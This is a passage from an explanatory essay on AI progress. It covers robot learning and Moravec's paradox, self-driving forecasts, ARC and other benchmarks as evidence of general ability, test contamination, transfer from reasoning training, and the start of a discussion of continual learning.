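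No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers randomly vary the friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors between simulated runs. A network that works across all these variations will often work on the real robot. Miki, Lee and colleagues used this approach in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022). Their four-legged robot completed a mountain hike in Switzerland in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's suggested time for people.

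The same approach works for humanoids. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a network that controls a humanoid's whole body with about 1.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It needed no further training when its developers moved it from simulation to a real robot. HOVER accepts commands from a joystick, motion capture or another AI model, so the model that decides where the robot goes doesn't also have to keep it balanced.

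Simulation is less useful for teaching robots to use their hands than for teaching them to walk. Feet mostly touch hard ground, which is fairly easy to simulate, but hands also have to handle cloth, cables, food and liquids. Developers therefore rely much more on demonstrations by people to teach hand skills.

### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and outputs movements. Developers usually build and use one as follows:

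1. They start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, which can tell a mug from a bowl and knows what a shelf is.

2. People operate robots by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation. At each instant a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the movement that the operator commanded.

3. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the operator's movement from the images, the joint positions and the instruction.

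4. In use, the robot carries out a short stretch of the predicted movement, takes new images and asks the network for the next stretch.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) divided each component of a movement, such as how far to move the gripper to the left, into 256 possible values. It could then output movements as tokens, just as a language model outputs words. π0 (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, outputs a block of 50 successive movements as continuous numbers. In training, a program mixes a recorded block A with random noise ε in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

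$$A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The network v receives this mixture and the robot's observations o, and training makes the following quantity smaller:

$$\lVert v(A^{\tau},o)-(A-\varepsilon)\rVert^{2}$$

A − ε is the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. To produce a movement, the model starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the direction that the network predicts. If half the operators reached around a bottle to the left and half to the right, a network trained simply to predict the average movement would knock the bottle over, whereas a model that starts from random noise ends up on one side or the other.

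Teleoperation is slow and expensive, but unlike a video of a person, it records the exact commands that produced each movement. The roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that someone typically has to teleoperate the robot through a task hundreds of times. According to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*, Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, on a mix of teleoperation, video and simulation, but complex tasks still need specific training.

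Longer tasks also require planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a separate reasoning model that watches the room, divides the job into steps, passes them to the vision-language-action model and checks whether each has worked. A version of the system small enough to run on the robot itself usually needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed body. Previously, teams had to collect most of their data again for each new robot.

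### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning only very recently. People find the older skills easy because the brain carries them out mostly unconsciously.

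Others, such as Ma in *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs*, state the paradox in terms of computation, saying that high-level reasoning needs little and basic sensorimotor skills need a great deal. That version now looks wrong, since HOVER can move a humanoid's body with a network about 100,000 times smaller than GPT-3.

A shortage of data explains more of the gap. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens of text, which would take a person about 1,700 years to read without stopping, and later models have used far more. π0 learned from about 10,000 hours, or 14 months, of robot data. People had already written the text for their own purposes, but companies have to pay for nearly every hour of robot data.

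Reliability is another difficulty. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that if a program copying an expert makes a mistake with a small probability ε at each step, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to εT² rather than εT. A task ten times as long may therefore produce a hundred times as many mistakes. This happens because one mistake can put the robot in a position the expert was never in, where the demonstrations give no guidance and further mistakes are likely. Developers reduce the problem by also recording how operators rescue a robot that has gone wrong.

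In February, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded the best robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*, and their results fit these explanations. Robots were in full commercial use for warehouse picking and underwater inspection, and in pilot use for food delivery and carrying people around buildings. In the laboratory, they could fold laundry, tidy a bedroom and sort packages reasonably well. They had serious trouble with five other tasks, including cleaning a kitchen and watering plants, and had managed only parts of cooking and assembling IKEA furniture.

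Robots were better at navigation than at handling objects because navigation requires less precision. A robot can be ten centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking worked because companies could design the surroundings to suit the robot, and roboticists put its reliability above 99%. Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without extensive retraining. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider speed less important because a robot can work 20 hours a day.

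### Brooks's case about dexterity

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that humanoid robots won't become dexterous through more of the same training data. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and in one experiment a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to light a match. Companies train humanoids mainly on videos and teleoperation, which record almost nothing of what a hand feels. Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images only after engineers worked out how to capture the right signals, and that nobody has yet done this for touch.

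Holson's experience is the best reply so far. In 2025 he published a set of household challenges for robots. He thought some of them, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence completed both within months using cameras and simple grippers, without force sensing. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do, and that more video demonstrations had apparently been enough.

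The reply refutes the claim that these tasks are impossible without touch, but Brooks's argument is about human-level dexterity. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% reliability on the challenges, took around five times as long as a person to use the key, and were not shown to be able to open other locks. Engineers can also add touch sensors, as Amazon did with its warehouse robot Vulcan. If touch proves essential, Brooks is right about today's training data, but robots could still become dexterous with better data.

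Brooks also claimed that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way" (quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*), but this claim has fared worse. In September 2026 a member of OpenAI's robotics staff gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the results after five iterations astonishingly good. Two months later, general-purpose language models ranked first and second in a comparison of robot controllers in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every model designed for robots.

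These models control a robot mostly by writing code and calling other software. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained in advance. So Brooks may still be right that language does little for the fine control of fingers. Language does help with deciding what to do and noticing when something has gone wrong.

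### Robots in late 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, while the previous model had a 0% success rate on both tasks. In July, the previous model tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

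Humanoid robots running the new model also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials or the speed of the line, which makes it hard to compare the robots with workers. If the 96% refers to single brackets, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would get about 20 wrong.

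General-purpose language models have improved even faster. The robotics company XDOF tests them on 16 tasks using a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. The average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model was also the first to unfold a T-shirt, after various models had failed 143 times.

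*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports how well language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and then faced ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at adding numbers on an abacus, playing a melody on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a moving cart. However, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. These results still fit Moravec's paradox quite well, the observation that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines.

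Playground, which evaluates robots commercially, tracked five benchmarks over a longer period. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Much of the overall jump came from two models released eight days apart, so the recent pace may not last. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun to train their general models specifically for robots, because the newest top models control robots far better than their coding scores would predict. If so, the gains are weaker evidence of how well general ability carries over to new domains.

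In one comparison, the best language model succeeds about one time in ten on the hardest real-robot tasks. Each completed task takes about half an hour and costs $115 in tokens, far more than a person would charge for most household chores.

### Self-driving forecasts and what happened

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program a computer to do. Three years later, Boss and rival self-driving cars were handling traffic at junctions. Google began its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. By the mid-2010s, when predictions about self-driving cars were wrong, they were usually too optimistic.

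| Forecast | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars for ordinary people within five years | Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Elon Musk, 2016 | Tesla missed the date |
| Driverless taxis without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford, 2016 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
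| Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Human drivers still provided almost all rides in 2021 |
| Driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | General Motors, 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise charged its first driverless fares in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Elon Musk, 2019 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

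Brin's forecast was about three years early, and the forecasts of large fleets were off by more. All of these forecasts came from companies that wanted investors or customers, and they followed impressive demonstrations. A demonstration shows that a car can handle common situations, but a public service also has to handle rare ones, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

Safety on that scale also takes a long time to prove. Kalra and Paddock of RAND worked out how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If fatal crashes happen at a rate R per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−Rn). For a fleet with no fatal crashes to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than R, that chance must be at most 5%, which gives

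$$n\geq\frac{\ln 20}{R}\approx\frac{3}{R}$$

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

Waymo has now driven about that far, and its cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference, because injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, but the analysis is Waymo's own.

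Waymo's self-driving cars still make mistakes that few people would. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. The cars can have a good average record over millions of ordinary miles and still show poor judgement in unusual situations.

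People sometimes use the thirteen years between Boss's win and Waymo's public service to estimate how long general AI will take after its first impressive demonstrations. The comparison is weaker for work that someone can check before it has any effect. A lawyer can correct an error in a draft contract before anyone signs it, but a self-driving car's error can cause a crash before anyone has time to correct it.

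### Whether general AI needs a body

A body may help a system to learn, but the evidence suggests that most cognitive work doesn't require one. Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that intelligence has to be grounded in sensing and acting in the physical world. If he was right, a system without a body could not become generally intelligent, and slow progress in robotics would be a strong reason to doubt that general AI is near. But language models have since learned to prove theorems and write software almost entirely from text, images and code. Some people born with severe motor disabilities also have excellent general intelligence, although they do have human senses.

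Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's test leave out physical work, so most robot failures are not evidence that general AI in either sense is far away. However, Competent AGI does include learning new skills. According to The Next Web, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, told reporters that robots still learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. Robot failures are evidence that Competent AGI is far away if they happen because the underlying models learn slowly, but not if they happen because the robots lack touch sensors or robot data.

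Full automation of labor requires machines that can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, including plumbing, nursing and roofing. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected it decades after HLMI. It cannot arrive before the slowest part is finished:

$$T_{\text{full automation}}=\max(T_{\text{cognitive}},\,T_{\text{physical}})$$

Under this definition, the record in robotics is direct evidence against an early date, no matter how quickly AI advances in mathematics. The same is true under the 2023 wording of HLMI, which also covers physical tasks.

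The two dates on the right are linked, because AI that could do all cognitive work could also do robotics research and operate the robots. *Robot-Use Agents* argues that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot as a tool, much as they already use software, although delays and unreliability still limit this. General AI might therefore lead to capable robots considerably sooner. Factories would still have to build them, and they would need enough hours of operation to show that they were safe around people.

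## Whether success at hard tasks shows general ability

Premise (2) is that AI's successes are steps towards general ability and not isolated skills. Researchers in earlier decades assumed the same about programs that did not lead to general ability, so the premise needs better support than the difficulty of the tasks that machines have mastered.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel warned AI researchers against treating an early success as the first step towards a complete one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed this warning in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The fallacy is to assume that all work on AI lies along one path to general AI, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus credits his brother Stuart with the best-known illustration, in which someone claims that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress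 towards landing on the moon. Each branch brings the monkey nearer to the moon, but it can climb no higher than the top of the tree, and no one could predict this limit from how fast it climbs.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies, the first of which was the assumption that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She argued that this assumption had led people to describe Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 in turn as first steps towards something much larger. In her view, a lack of common sense had always been the obstacle to progress along this supposed continuum.

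Deep Blue and Watson support her argument, since neither led to a more general system. GPT-3 fits it less well, because OpenAI kept extending the same approach and its later models prove theorems and control robots. Her argument still holds, because it concerns what observers could reasonably infer at the time. An approach may well keep producing progress, but its early success is not enough to show that it will.

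### Chess and the opposite error

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that only a program with general intelligence could beat every human player at chess, and that such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, beat the world champion by searching through millions of positions a second.

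Hofstadter's guess was natural, because people need general abilities such as memory, planning and concentration to become good at chess. A machine may be able to reach the same result without any of them. A task's difficulty for people is therefore poor evidence of what a machine needs to do it.

The same book describes the opposite error, in which people stop regarding an ability as part of real thinking once a program has it. Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the "theorem" that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Someone who always reasoned this way could never accept any achievement as evidence of general AI, even if machines came to do everything people can.

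After Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought", and said he now realized that it didn't. Hofstadter had a better reason for changing his mind than the win itself, though his reaction resembles Tesler's theorem. People knew how Deep Blue chose its moves and could see that it was useless for anything else. A critic would need similar evidence about a language model to dismiss its proof in the same way.

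### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a way to tell such cases apart in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill is how well a system performs a particular task. The intelligence of a system is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. Chollet points out that developers can buy almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or adding training data, and that this hides how well the system can generalize. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

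$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}P_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

T is a task in the chosen scope, θ is the level of skill required, and ω is the value placed on reaching it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and P_C is the probability of that course. GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that the training does not already supply. The denominator is the sum of P_T, the share of the solution present in the system from the start, and E, the relevant information the system received in training. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate these quantities exactly.

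Deep Blue's designers built in almost all of its skill. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules but needed 44 million games of chess. Both played at a superhuman level but learned inefficiently. A person who picks up an unfamiliar card game in ten minutes learns efficiently, even if they play it badly.

### Three generations of ARC

Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce the second. In one puzzle, the first grid is 3 by 3 and the second is 9 by 9, divided into nine blocks that match the positions of the small grid's cells. Where the small grid has a colored cell, the block is a copy of the whole small grid, and the other blocks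 are empty. Rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing one helps little with the next. Chollet also wanted people and machines to start with similar prior knowledge, so the puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

*H-ARC* (2024), by LeGris and colleagues, reports that people solved 64% of ARC's public evaluation puzzles on average. GPT-3 solved none. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Costs then fell quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these tests, lists a score of 84.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at $0.17 a puzzle.

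ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested the puzzles on members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. The average participant scored 60%. In May 2025 the best models scored 3%, which *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats as too low to be meaningful. By December 2025, ARC Prize had reported scores of 24% for the winner of its annual contest (at $0.20 a puzzle), 37.6% for the best commercial model ($2.20) and 54% for a system built on a commercial model (about $30). GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The 2026 contest, whose entries must run offline on limited hardware, ended in December with a winning score of 91.25% on hidden puzzles, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

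ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions. They have to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) describes 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55. For each level that a system completes, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions it took, a, with a human baseline, h:

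$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The score for a level can't exceed 115%. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Only actions in the game count, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can think for any length of time without penalty. The score therefore reflects how much experience of a new game a system needs, which is part of what Chollet's E measures.

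When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, beating the previous AI record of 7.8% held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had solved five games that no earlier model had solved, four of them at or above human level.

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in September depended on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The adapter seems to make the comparison with human players fairer, because they also remember what they were thinking a move ago. With it, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the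 median successful person on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 per game before bonuses.

By early December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup, 81.2%, according to Faisal.

### What a solved test shows

AI systems took less time to pass 85% on each version of ARC than on the one before. It took them five years on ARC-AGI-1, at most fifteen months on ARC-AGI-2 and, with the adapter, about five months on ARC-AGI-3. This is good evidence that AI is getting better at unfamiliar problems, at least in these formats.

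The near-zero starting scores are weaker evidence in the other direction. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tests as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so their designers look for tasks that current systems fail. A low first score confirms that such tasks still exist, but it doesn't show how long AI systems will keep failing them.

A new version of a benchmark can, however, reveal weaknesses that the old one did not test. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It could infer a rule from examples chosen by someone else, but it was poor at exploring a game to find its own examples. Some of the gap came from the test setup, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain to preserving the model's reasoning and compressing its history.

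Chollet has suggested that general AI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in early 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people can't do those tasks either, a low score will not be evidence against human-level AI.

A system can also do fairly well on ARC without general ability. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents a program without a neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 36% on the contest's public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2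 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, and attributes these scores to many separate choices in design and training. People engineered systems like these for the test, as they engineered Deep Blue for chess. A high score is better evidence of general ability when it comes from a model that people also use for thousands of other purposes.

A model may still reach the right answer using the wrong rule. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, asked models to state the rules they had used on simple ARC-style puzzles. The best models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but their rules relied more often than people's on superficial features that happened to work. ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder to succeed with such rules, because a rule that works by luck on one level is likely to fail on a later one.

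A perfect ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't show that a model learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's full sense. The score counts actions within the game but leaves out what the model learned beforehand, which may include practice on similar games. ARC Prize does not describe Astra as AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### A test of ten cognitive domains

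ARC tests how well a system handles novelty in one narrow format. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of breadth. It defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analyzing which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

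The test has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI. Each domain has narrower parts. General knowledge, for example, covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 points each. Hendrycks and colleagues specify what a system must be able to do but provide no fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

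| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, such as remembering a user's correction and applying it from then on. GPT-5 scored poorly on retrieval partly because it tends to make up facts.

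These scores are now out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-2, so its successors have almost certainly improved at on-the-spot reasoning. It is less clear how much they have improved at long-term memory.

The total also depends on how one combines the domains. Hendrycks and colleagues take the ordinary average, which lets excellent mathematics make up for a complete lack of memory. The ordinary average is one member of a family of averages of the ten domain scores x:

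$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest domains, and as p approaches 0 a single score of zero pulls the result to zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages the results over a range of p values and gets about 24% for GPT-5. The lower figure is probably closer to what most people mean by general ability, since an employee who forgot everything each evening would struggle in most jobs. However, an agent that keeps written notes can partly make up for this weakness.

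Aguilera Briones identifies another limit. The test covers many domains but does not require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. In principle, developers could reach 100% by training for the ten domains one at a time. A system that did well on both this test and ARC would be a stronger candidate for general AI than one that did well on either alone.

### Uneven ability

GPT-5's scores are an example of what is often called "jagged" ability, in which a system outperforms experts at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a more extreme example, with a mix of abilities that would be hard to imagine in a person. It had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about covering networks with loops, when it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary members of the public can finish.

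People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so a person's score on a single hard exam is some evidence of their general ability. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in 591 language models, using 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Models that did well on one test also tended to do well on others, which is evidence for premise (2).

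The common factor may simply be scale, since models with more parameters and training data tend to do better at everything those data cover. The factor still helps predict how future models will do on similar tests. It is much less useful for predicting abilities the tests leave out, and nearly all the tests in such studies consist of short written questions.

### Contamination of test data

A test is contaminated when its questions or close copies of them are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering the answers. To measure this effect, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote about a thousand new problems to match a popular public set (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

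On ARC-AGI-1, eight systems tested on both public and hidden puzzles scored 5 to 38 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* notes that the hidden puzzles may be harder, so contamination is only one possible cause of the gap.

Hidden questions prevent a model from memorizing answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar questions. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a sign of this in Google's Gemini 3. Models receive ARC's colored grids as digits. The prompt didn't mention ARC or colors, yet Gemini 3's reasoning used the correct ARC color for each digit, so it must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. It still had to work out the rules of the hidden puzzles, but it was much more familiar with this kind of puzzle than the people in the human baseline.

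Contamination can't explain a solution to an open problem, because there was no published answer for the model to have memorized. That makes the mathematical results of 2026 clearer evidence of ability than almost any benchmark, but they don't by themselves show whether the ability transfers beyond mathematics.

### Whether training on checkable tasks transfers

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems in mathematics and programming whose answers can be checked. If this training improves reasoning in general, success in mathematics is also a sign of progress in law, management and scientific judgement. If it doesn't, models could become superhuman at checkable tasks and remain mediocre at others.

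Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 open models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had improved little in other fields. They also trained one model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over to other fields, while training the model to copy worked solutions often made it worse in those fields.

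Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested how well reinforcement learning transfers between six kinds of checkable task in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the reinforcement learning used problems from other domains. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on those tasks. This is probably because models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science before reinforcement learning begins, so even unrelated practice can bring out what they have already learned.

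Both studies used models far smaller than those of late 2026, which train on a much wider range of tasks. The studies suggest that transfer is partial and is strongest in subjects covered in the model's training text. Most professional work is well represented in text, which favors premise (2), but people also pick up knowledge on the job that they never write down.

### Which achievements support the premise

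An achievement supports premise (2) to the extent that the same system also succeeds at tasks its developers did not prepare it for. By this standard, Deep Blue's and Watson's victories and AlphaFold's predictions provide almost no support, although AlphaFold's predictions may be the most useful of the three achievements. A contest entry engineered for ARC provides little more support.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are moderate evidence of general ability. They required solutions that nobody had written down, and came from general language models rather than programs built for a single conjecture. But training on checkable answers works best in mathematics, so another hundred proofs would add much less evidence than the first few.

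Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of general ability than a mathematical proof is. The games are far easier than research mathematics, but the model had to discover the rules and the goal for itself. General-purpose models that control robots are similar evidence if their developers did not train them specifically to do so. Companies rarely disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to check either case.

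Premise (2) is therefore much better supported than it was when Deep Blue won, but the evidence favors a weaker version of it, in which recent successes are steps towards an ability that is broad but still uneven. The strongest further support would come from success in the domain where GPT-5 scored zero. If a model learned an unfamiliar job over several months, remembered its mistakes and improved as a new employee does, it would show a general ability that neither a proof nor a puzzle game tests.

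## Whether current methods lack something essential

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory might be a gap that later models fill, or it might follow from the way developers build all such models. Many critics of premise (2), that recent successes are steps towards general ability, take the second view. Their arguments mostly share a form:

(a) General AI requires some ability X.

(b) The methods behind recent progress cannot produce X, however far developers extend them.

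Therefore no amount of that kind of progress leads to general AI.

Abilities or features that current methods are said to lack include learning on the job, a model of the physical world, and a body. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) restated well-known versions of this argument in terms of the theory of computation. Surprisingly many amounted to the claim that a neural network could represent the ability but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. New results can test such claims.

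### Learning after training

A language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. Information a user provides goes into the model's context, the text available to it while answering, and disappears with that context. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones.

Developers could keep training a model on each day's work, but new training tends to overwrite what the network already knows. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one, because the same parameters stored both skills. A remedy from 2017, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change the parameters that matter most to old skills. Training on a new task then reduces

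$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

L_new is the error on the new task, θ* holds the old parameter values, F estimates how much the old skills depend on each parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty slows forgetting, but each new skill leaves fewer parameters free to change.

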